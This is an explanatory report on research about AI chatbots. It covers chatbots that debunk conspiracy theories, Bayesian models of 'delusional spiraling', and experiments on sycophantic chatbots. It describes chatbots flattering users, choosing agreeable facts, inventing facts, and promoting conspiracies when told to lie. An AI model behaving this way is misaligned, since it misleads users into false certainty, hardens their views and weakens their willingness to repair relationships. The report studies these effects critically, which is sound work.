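In mid-2026, Science published an editorial expression of concern about the article. Journals use these notices to warn readers about possible problems while they investigate. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset had made some of the published values hard to reproduce. The authors investigated and found that their analysis code had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a mistake in merging files had added rows to the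 public dataset that did not belong.

In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in the article's public data archive. After screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second 1,346. The primary analyses include the 2,044 people who rated their theory both before and after the conversation, down from 2,190 in the original article. The corrected abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, extended to other theories and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

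Costello and his coauthors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. "None of the findings or conclusions will change," Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. It is not clear whether Science has finished its own evaluation.

These errors probably didn't create the effect. The corrected analyses include only about 7% fewer people, and the original effect was far too large to depend on a few misplaced rows. But the researchers did the reanalysis themselves, so experiments with new participants are better evidence.

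### Replications and other false beliefs

Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers behind the Facebook experiment on like-minded posts, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the original chatbot results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Their independence matters because at least two of the three original authors worked on nearly every other follow-up. But the effect sizes haven't been published, so it is hard to know how closely the Dartmouth results match. The original authors also repeated the treatment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in *Just the Facts* (2026), and again found that it substantially reduced belief.

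The researchers also opened their chatbot, DebunkBot, to the public. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at visitors who finished a conversation and allowed researchers to use their data. Afterwards, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% were as certain as before and 17% were more certain.

Dollman presents this as a replication, but there was no control group. People rarely place a slider in the same spot twice, so some of these changes would have happened after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as pets. The 17% may include people who became more certain because the chatbot annoyed them, but it may equally consist of people who moved the slider slightly. Some visitors were probably joking, since one theory they described was that birds aren't real. The most common pair of answers, given by 9% of people, was 100 before and 100 after.

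In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose beliefs that should be especially hard to shift, because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk their belief. Others talked to it about working from home, and a third group read a message that described their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

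The debunking dialogue lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat, or 16% of the starting level. That is between the two results from the 2024 article, which used a different company's model. The effect was weaker among people with the strongest overall belief in antisemitic theories. The dialogue did not change how favourably participants as a whole felt about Jews. But among the 266 people across the three groups who started out unfavourable, those who had the debunking dialogue ended up 7.3 points warmer than those who had the unrelated chat.

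The effect faded more than in the 2024 experiment. About five weeks later, the researchers surveyed 896 of the participants again and estimated that roughly half of the immediate change remained. The debunking group's average confidence had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and had since risen only to 70.3, so about 80% of the initial drop remained. But the control group's confidence had also fallen slightly in the meantime, so the dialogue could explain less of the debunking group's remaining drop.

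Debunking is harder when the facts are still coming in. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After the attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Participants who suspected a conspiracy either talked to a debunking chatbot, discussed something unrelated with a chatbot or read a list of the known facts.

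The debunking dialogue lowered confidence by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk shooting, compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered confidence by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so reading the facts alone lowered it by only about one point. After the Trump shooting, the chatbot relied less on evidence than usual and more often urged people to be cautious while so little was known. That may be the right advice. At this stage nobody can show that every suspicion is wrong, so debunking can only aim to reduce unjustified confidence.

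These experiments give weaker evidence that debunking one theory protects people against others. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested another would-be assassin. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. But after the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up about an attack on a Michigan church found no significant difference. The debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero.

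The smallest effects come from *Dialogues on Democracy*, in which Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tried to debunk the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election. Before the 2024 election, they ran experiments with 1,170 and 598 people, most of whom had voted for Trump in 2020. In the second experiment, an evidence-based chat lowered belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 2.8 points, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. In the first, the difference was 2.5 points, but the comparison chatbot also argued against the fraud claim, though it was told not to use reasoning or counterevidence, so a comparison with an unrelated chat might have shown a larger effect.

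Uneven dropout makes the first election experiment harder to interpret. Among people who used a chat window, 15% of those assigned to the evidence-based chatbot dropped out, compared with 7% for the chatbot that avoided reasoning. If the people who most disliked hearing counterevidence were the ones who left, the evidence-based chat would look more effective than it was. Dropout was much more even in the second experiment.

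| Experiment | Belief | Comparison | People | Average fall (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first | Theory of the person's choice | Unrelated chat | 748, corrected | 16.8, as published in 2024 |
| Costello and colleagues, second | Theory of the person's choice | Unrelated chat | 1,346, corrected | 12.3, as published in 2024 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic theory | Unrelated chat | 1,224 | 13.1 |
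| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, first | Theory about the Trump shooting | Unrelated chat | 472 | 7.0 |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, second | Theory about the Kirk shooting | Unrelated chat | 1,042 | 7.5 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, first | Fraud decided the 2020 election | Chat that avoided reasoning | 1,170 | 2.5 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, second | Fraud decided the 2020 election | Unrelated chat | 598 | 2.8 |

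Belief in election fraud moved much less in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments than in the 2024 article, where people who raised the same theory moved by 10.6 points. One possible reason is that Hopkins and colleagues' main measure asked about fraud in general, whereas the earlier experiments used a summary of each person's own claim. But Hopkins and colleagues also measured confidence in such a summary, and it fell by only 3.1 points in their second experiment.

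Who the participants were may matter more. Their average age was about 56, nearly all were conservative, and the candidate most of them had supported in 2020 was running again. Still, a link to identity does not by itself make a belief immovable. Antisemitic theories are also tied to identity, and confidence in those fell by 13 points.

### Did people change their minds or just their answers?

Participants can often guess what researchers hope to find, and in a debunking dialogue the desired answer is obvious. Some may lower their belief ratings to be helpful.

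Rabb and colleagues included the short message about dangerous conspiracy theories partly to check whether people were just trying to please the researchers. From it, people could tell which answer the researchers would approve of, but it gave no evidence. If the wish to please explained the results, the message should have worked about as well as the dialogue. But it lowered confidence by only about 4 points relative to the unrelated chat, compared with 13 for the dialogue.

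The test is imperfect because someone who has just spent several minutes with a polite, patient chatbot may feel more pressure to concede something than someone who has read one accusing message. A chatbot that argues without evidence is a better comparison, and in *Just the Facts* such a chatbot had a much smaller effect.

In the second election experiment, however, a similar chatbot produced a 3.3-point drop in the belief that fraud had changed the outcome, about the same as the evidence-based one. That drop could reflect people simply yielding to pressure. But only the evidence-based chatbot changed how people rated the specific claim they had made themselves. Politeness could therefore explain much of a 3-point change on a general question, but it is a poor explanation for changes of 13 or 17 points.

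The follow-ups also count against the idea that people answered to please the chatbot, because they had less reason to do so weeks later. Some may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent, though. In the second 2024 experiment, people also said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but that too is a self-report.

Ratings may also have fallen because people conceded a detail but kept the theory. The sentence they rated often included their own evidence. If Ruth rates "The shadows prove that the Moon landings were fake", she can lower her rating because she was wrong about the shadows and still think that NASA faked the landings. To check this, Costello and colleagues looked at 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of 15 standard theories worded in advance. Belief in the standard version fell by 12.0 points relative to the control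 group. Rabb and colleagues found a similar fall of 11.7 points on their standard questions, so most of the change seems to have been in people's belief in the theory itself.

### Who would talk to a debunking chatbot?

All the randomized experiments relied on people who take online surveys. In the 2024 experiments, participants also had to write coherently about their beliefs before the conversation began. Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with less attentive survey-takers, and belief still fell by 11.0 points. But they caution that they had not tested people from other countries or people active in conspiracy groups.

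Outside an experiment, nobody pays Ruth to tell a chatbot why she doubts the Moon landings and then read three long replies. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to do this, and data on DebunkBot's public visitors give that view some support. Dollman found that 68% of the visitors who reported their politics leaned towards the Democrats, and that more had a doctorate than had only finished high school. The results exclude about a third of visitors, who refused to let researchers use their data and may well have been the most suspicious.

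One way around this is to have the chatbot approach the believer. The Wall Street Journal interview *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) reports that such chatbots, which it calls "debunkbots", are coming to X and Facebook, where they would reply to posts and other readers would see the rebuttals. In the experiments, by contrast, people had agreed to a private conversation. A public correction might embarrass the person who posted the claim, even if it persuades some onlookers.

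### What about an ordinary chatbot?

In the debunking experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what the chatbot should argue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed how much that choice matters in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

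The debunking and promoting versions both substantially changed people's beliefs, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for debunking. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative. However, the debunking version produced more large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the promoting version. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

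If Ruth asks a default chatbot whether the Moon landings were fake, it will probably give her much of the same evidence as DebunkBot. But she might instead ask for the best arguments that the photographs are fake, or leave as soon as the chatbot disagrees with her. In the experiments, the chatbot was given each participant's belief and reasons at the start, and it kept returning to those reasons for three rounds.

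The results also concern claims that evidence can settle. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence because most are so implausible. Ruth's view of the minimum wage rests partly on values, so there may be no fact about it as decisive as an explanation of the shadows. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the same chatbot to move her political opinions by 15 points.

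The DebunkBot results count against the idea that challenging a strong belief usually backfires, because people became less sure on average after the chatbot responded to their own reasons. In contrast, when Bail and colleagues paid Republicans to follow a liberal bot on Twitter, the Republicans became more conservative. That bot retweeted prominent partisans and did not respond to its followers' views. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the kind of belief they measured, so they cannot show that the personal replies made the difference.

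In the same interview, Rand said commercial chatbots' information is mostly "pretty good", but they are also meant to validate users and give answers they like. When someone brings a false belief to an ordinary chatbot, accuracy conflicts with validation, and Rand considers it unclear how far the chatbot will correct the person rather than praise them.

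## How could an agreeable chatbot mislead even a rational person?

An agreeable chatbot can mislead a rational person if it chooses evidence that suits them but they think it chooses impartially. The person can weigh every message correctly and still become sure of something false. Two papers from 2026 work through the mathematics of how this certainty develops. If they are right, careful thinking is not enough to prevent it. Neither paper assumes that the person is gullible, enjoys flattery or wants the belief to be true.

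### Bayes' rule

The rational person in both papers follows Bayes' rule, which gives the exact amount by which new evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If Ruth thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true, she gives it odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. The University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* states the rule like this:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

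Suppose Ruth has no idea whether vaccines are dangerous, so her odds are 1. She then reads about a child who had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If she is 1.5 times as likely to see such a story when vaccines are dangerous as when they are safe, her odds rise to 1.5 and her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. A second, unrelated story of the same kind would raise her odds to 2.25 and her belief to 69%.

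The right likelihood ratio depends on how the story reached her. If she came across it by chance, 1.5 may be correct. But if a friend who knows she is worried went looking for it, the friend would probably have found something similar even if vaccines were safe. The ratio should then be close to 1, and the story should hardly change her mind. In both papers, the user treats a story that was picked for them as if it had turned up by chance.

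### Examples that fit the user's own theory

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example. An impartial chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and draw its examples from the real world. After enough examples, the user would settle on the hypothesis that best predicts the world. An agreeable chatbot instead gives examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as evidence about the world.

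As a result, the average belief stays the same while each person grows surer. Suppose 100 people all think there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that vaccines are dangerous, and forty tell it that they are safe. Suppose also that 60% of stories would be alarming if vaccines were dangerous, and 40% if they were safe. The chatbot then shows an alarming story to 36 of the sixty and 16 of the forty, or 52 people in all. Their belief rises to 69.2%. The other 48 people see a reassuring story, and their belief falls to 50%. The average is still exactly 60%.

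The group's average belief doesn't change because people who are 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous expect 52% of stories to be alarming, and that is the share they see. The result would be the same whether or not vaccines were safe, so the group learns nothing about their safety from the chatbot.

Someone who keeps telling the chatbot that vaccines are dangerous keeps getting stories from an imaginary world where that is true, and eventually becomes almost certain of it. After many conversations, about sixty people out of a hundred will be nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous and forty will be nearly sure that they are safe, even though the average probability they give to vaccines being dangerous is still 60%.

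### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with their number-rule game, a version of a psychology puzzle from 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something too narrow, such as "increases by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, players stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone has guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 doesn't reveal the mistake because it fits both the guess and the real rule, but 2-8-14 does because it fits only the real rule.

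| Version of the chatbot | Sequences it showed | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the player had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the player's rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with enthusiastic praise for the player | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the player's rule | 8.4% |
| Default | Its own choice | 5.9% |

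Players' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 points with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and 56.8 points with random sequences. So most of the gap between the default and random groups comes from players in the random group losing confidence. The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly, but it gave players little reason to doubt a rule that was usually wrong.

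Dropout was highest among players given random sequences, perhaps because they kept finding they were wrong, and lowest among those given confirming ones. This uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result, because even if all the missing players had kept their original confidence, the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer players would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant. The difference between the default and disconfirming versions was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The most striking comparison, between 5.9% and 29.5%, was exploratory and not one of the main predictions, although a gap that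 large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also conclude that the default chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm the player's guess. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many players found the rule or in how much players' confidence rose. But the researchers' test counted success rates as equivalent even if they differed by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's success rate, so it can rule out a large difference but not a moderate one.

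Players who received enthusiastic praise found the rule at least as often as those with the default chatbot. That fits the model, in which the choice of examples misleads people and flattery has no effect. It is harder to say how far the result applies outside the game, because players had no long-held beliefs about a rule for three numbers. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on political and social beliefs could be weaker or stronger.

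### A chatbot that picks agreeable facts

Each reply can also influence what the user says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a whole conversation to see where this leads. They use vaccines as an example, and assume that vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

1. Ruth voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says they are safe.
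2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 2/5 chance of being alarming and a 3/5 chance of being reassuring. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her.
4. Ruth updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked one of its facts at random and reported it truthfully. An alarming fact multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. A reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

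An impartial chatbot does what Ruth assumes in step 4. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making up a fact if necessary. A truthful but selective one also supports her opinion as well as it can, but only with real facts, so if both facts are reassuring, it has to give her a reassuring one. Neither agreeable chatbot is biased against vaccines, since each would also support her if she said that vaccines are safe.

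The truthful but selective chatbot is the most interesting case, because one might expect a steady supply of true facts to lead a rational person to the truth. The figures in the rest of this example were calculated for this report from the paper's settings and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose Ruth starts out 50% sure of something false. If she hears 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, her odds rise to 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1, and her belief reaches 99.2%. With 11 it would reach only 98.9%, so she needs a net total of 12 to be more than 99% sure.

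An impartial chatbot gives her an alarming fact 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the selective chatbot gives her an alarming fact unless both of its facts are reassuring. The chance of that is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so she hears an alarming fact 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears an alarming fact only if both facts are alarming, and the chance of that is 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%.

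The surer she is that vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so, and the more alarming facts she hears:

| Ruth's belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next fact is alarming | Belief after an alarming fact | Belief after a reassuring fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 78% | 61% |
| 80% | 54% | 86% | 73% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% | 86% |

When her belief in the danger is at 50%, the selective chatbot is no more misleading than an impartial one, because its bias when she says "dangerous" balances its opposite bias when she says "safe". But if she happens to hear a few alarming facts early on, they can push her belief higher. Once it passes about 71%, she can expect more alarming facts than reassuring ones, and her odds tend to grow.

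Measured in percentage points, her average belief starts to rise only above about 86%, because facts that agree with her move her less as she approaches certainty. At 80%, an alarming fact adds 6 points but a reassuring one takes away 7. Over many rounds, though, the balance of alarming and reassuring facts determines where she ends up, and that balance tips at 71%.

About 15% of people who started out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous would at some point become 99% sure if they talked to an agreeable chatbot for long enough. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% would. Most of the others who talked to the agreeable chatbot would end up nearly certain of the truth, because it would agree with them about that too.

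Real chatbots have far more than two facts to choose from. With ten facts, the selective chatbot could find an alarming one more than 99% of the time. It would say nothing false, yet be almost as agreeable as a chatbot that makes things up.

Like the selective chatbot, a ranked social media feed, which Chandra and colleagues do not discuss, shows each user a few items out of many. But the feed's items needn't be true, and it reacts less directly to what the user says. Ruth's feed has to infer her interests from her behaviour, whereas the chatbot responds to the opinion she has just typed. Search engines fall somewhere in between. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people typed narrow queries, such as one about the health risks of caffeine rather than its effects, and got results that matched.

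### How often do users spiral?

Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations in which the user started out 50% sure of a false claim. They varied how often the chatbot replied sycophantically rather than impartially, from 0% to 100% of the time in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

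This almost never happened with a fully impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the users when the chatbot always replied sycophantically and could make things up. Such a chatbot gives the user no information about the world, so the user is equally likely to become certain of the truth or of the falsehood. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were more common than with the impartial chatbot.

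To test whether made-up facts alone could cause the spirals, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, whatever the user had said. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. The sycophantic chatbot is worse because each fact it invents makes the user more likely to ask for another of the same kind.

Forcing the sycophantic chatbot to tell the truth reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Even when only 10% of its replies were selective, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot.

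### What if the user suspects flattery?

So far, Ruth has been rational in a limited sense. She reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. She never questions that assumption, even after the chatbot has agreed with her fifty times in a row, which would make a sensible person suspicious.

Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. After each reply, the user updates their beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot at the same time.

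Suppose Ruth knows that the chatbot always picks the more agreeable of two true facts. After saying that vaccines are dangerous, she would hear an alarming fact 84% of the time if they were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe, so hearing one should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by 1.31 rather than 1.5. A reassuring fact would be much stronger evidence than before and should divide her odds by 2.25, because both facts must have been reassuring. If the chatbot can also make things up and always agrees with her, its agreement is not evidence and she should ignore it.

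In the simulations, the informed user was much less likely to spiral. But when the chatbot could make things up, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became so obvious that users stopped trusting the chatbot, so they learned little about vaccines and stayed unsure.

The truthful but selective chatbot misled informed users more than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy. A run of agreeable facts could mean that the chatbot is choosing facts to please Ruth, or that she is right. If she happens to hear a misleading run early on, she may settle on the wrong explanation.

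Bayes' rule limits how often a chatbot can mislead informed users. A rational person whose assumptions are sound should be wrong only about once in every hundred times that they are 99% sure. So, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that the informed user considers possible, at most about 1% of users who start out 50% sure of the falsehood can ever become 99% sure of it. For informed users, the paper therefore shows that sycophancy makes a rare error somewhat more common. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

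### How realistic are the assumptions?

In both models, the user treats every message as a separate piece of evidence. Twelve alarming facts take Ruth to 99% only if each adds information that the others don't. In a real conversation, a chatbot may describe the same study in several ways. If all 12 messages came from one study, they should count as one fact and take her from 50% to 60%. Someone who missed this would make the same mistake as Wittgenstein's newspaper reader. Real users may therefore become even surer than the models predict for the same amount of evidence, but that would be a failure of reasoning, which the models were designed to exclude.

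In the models, users also state their own opinion in every round. If Ruth asked a neutral question, the chatbot would have no stated opinion to agree with. She could also tell it the opposite of what she believes and see whether it then gives evidence for that view. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) suggest a similar test in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, in which the user starts several separate conversations with slightly different leanings and checks whether the answers conflict.

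The most important assumption is that users don't discount the chatbot's agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a rival model in which users do discount it. Suppose Ruth's position on the minimum wage is 60 and Tom's is 40, and the chatbot's honest estimate of the best answer is 50. It shifts its answer 10 points towards the user's side, so it tells Ruth 60 and Tom 40. If both expect exactly this shift, they can undo it and recover the honest estimate of 50. If they then give equal weight to that estimate and their own view, Ruth ends at 55 and Tom at 45, so their views move closer together even though the chatbot flattered them both.

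The correction fails if Ruth and Tom misjudge how much the chatbot flatters them. If it shifts its answers by 20 points and they expect only 10, Ruth stays at 60 and Tom stays at 40. If they expect no flattery and get 20 points of it, Ruth moves to 65 and Tom to 35. In this model, the effect depends on the gap between the flattery people get and the flattery they expect. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that their experiment fits users who discount sycophancy on average.

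This model and the one with informed users are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate the average effect of a single piece of advice, and find that well-informed users learn from it. Chandra and colleagues count the few people whose beliefs end up badly wrong over 100 rounds. A chatbot could bring most users' beliefs closer together and still leave a small number nearly certain of something false. The models' results differ more for users who don't expect flattery, and we can't tell from the mathematics how many such users there are.

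Finally, Ruth hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. This may be nearly true of someone who talks to one for hours every day, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that the chat logs of 19 people in delusional conversations are consistent with a feedback loop. But most people also have friends, doctors and news sites. If Ruth also heard a few facts chosen at random in each round, they would be reassuring more often than not, and would pull her back towards the truth.

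Ghosh and colleagues add evidence from the internet to a different model of the same loop. The loop's strength depends on how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. When the loop is weak, the user's scepticism keeps their belief moderate. Above a threshold strength, the user settles into one of two extreme beliefs, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. Authentic evidence can still reverse a false belief if it is strong enough, but this is harder if the chatbot selects the evidence to suit the user, because the evidence then becomes part of the loop. Ghosh and colleagues did not use data from real people to estimate the strength of any of these forces, so their model shows only what could happen.

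Outside sources also help only if people consult them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers users who check an answer more often when it surprises them. If Ruth expects to hear that vaccines are dangerous, she may look up an answer that says they are safe and accept one that says they are dangerous. She would then miss the errors that agree with her.

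Cheng and Reshidi's main result is that this habit can make a chatbot sycophantic. They assume that a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones the company advertises. If users checked all answers equally often, the best strategy for a less reliable chatbot would be to exaggerate, because bold answers suggest good information. If users check surprising answers much more often, it helps to move some answers closer to what the user already believes, since those are less likely to be checked. This can happen even if the company never rewards agreement. Nobody has shown that companies train chatbots with this in mind, but the model suggests why sycophancy could persist even if developers stopped training chatbots on what users like.

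## Do agreeable chatbots harden beliefs in experiments?

When researchers told chatbots to agree with people about politics, people's views became slightly more extreme and more certain. A default chatbot had no clear effect on how extreme their views were. On practical decisions, a default chatbot argued mostly for whatever the user already favoured, yet the views of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. These people also felt more confident in their choices.

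These results come from three teams, who studied political issues, personal quarrels and economic decisions. The teams compared agreeable chatbots with different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about how much harm these chatbots do.

### Political issues

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view of gun control. For another, they told it to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a default chatbot, and a control group chatted about owning dogs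 and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty. On a 100-point scale, the agreeable chatbot would move Ruth's position on the minimum wage from 60 to about 63, and the disagreeable one would move it to about 58. These changes are small, roughly the size of the one Liu and colleagues found among conservatives in one of their experiments with slanted video recommendations. But the chatbot conversations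 were brief, and people can have many of them.

Rathje and colleagues had expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme as well. Iyer reports that default GPT-4o did not significantly do so, and Conlon and Schwardmann also read the paper as showing no effect of standard models on political attitudes. A small effect could have gone undetected, since even the agreeable chatbot's effect was under 3 points, and one a third that size would be hard to distinguish from zero. Still, these experiments give no good evidence that an ordinary chatbot makes people's politics more extreme.

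An agreeable chatbot tells Ruth that her view is reasonable and gives her facts that support it. In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, the researchers tested these separately. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots used facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When both kinds used facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When neither did, there was no difference.

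So the one-sided facts seem to have moved people's opinions, as Batista and Griffiths's model would predict, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that cutting only the validation would make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less polarizing.

Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both to take a side. In the Bayesian models, users make their worst errors when they mistake a selective chatbot for an impartial one, and many of these participants apparently made that mistake.

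### Personal quarrels

People also ask chatbots whether their own behavior was wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, then tested how this affected people.

The researchers first took 3,027 requests for advice and counted how often each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so nearly nine times out of ten, compared with 39% of the time for humans. The main result is reported as the models endorsing users' actions 49% more often than humans, but this is a difference in percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%, whereas a chart published by the technology news site The Decoder shows them between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

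That rate excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly declined to, so for the median model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The models may therefore have avoided taking sides most of the time, and almost always chosen the user's side when they did take one. The human replies are also an imperfect standard. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that these came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

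The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the author. The models sided with the author in 51% of these cases. The researchers also tested the models on a set of harmful actions, including lying about having sent documents and pasting a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action.

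The experiments involved 2,405 people. Of these, 1,605 imagined themselves in a quarrel that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. The other 800 remembered a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot designed to be either agreeable or critical. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

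| | How far "in the right" people felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

The table shows how people who got the agreeable reply differed from people who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7. Cheng and colleagues call the first column conviction, but it measures how right people thought they were, not how sure they were of that judgment. In the live chat, the average rating in this column was about 25% higher with the agreeable chatbot, which implies roughly 5.2, compared with 4.2 for the critical one. The midpoint is 4, so people who had talked to the critical chatbot were, on average, close to saying that both sides had a point.

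Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. This is stronger evidence than a rating because it shows what people wrote when they had the chance to apologize.

In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply, though an AI had written every reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but the agreeable reply influenced both groups about equally. In the first experiment, a warm, humanlike tone made no difference to people's judgements either. Their judgements depended on whose side the reply took, and the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

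In the imagined quarrels, the agreeable reply moved people away from the Reddit majority's verdict, and so toward error if we trust that vote. The real quarrels had no such verdict, so some of the people who refused to apologize may have been right.

The experiments' main weakness is that they compared an agreeable chatbot only with a critical one. Without a group that got a neutral reply or no reply, they can't show how much of the difference arose because the agreeable chatbot hardened people's views and how much because the critical one softened them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

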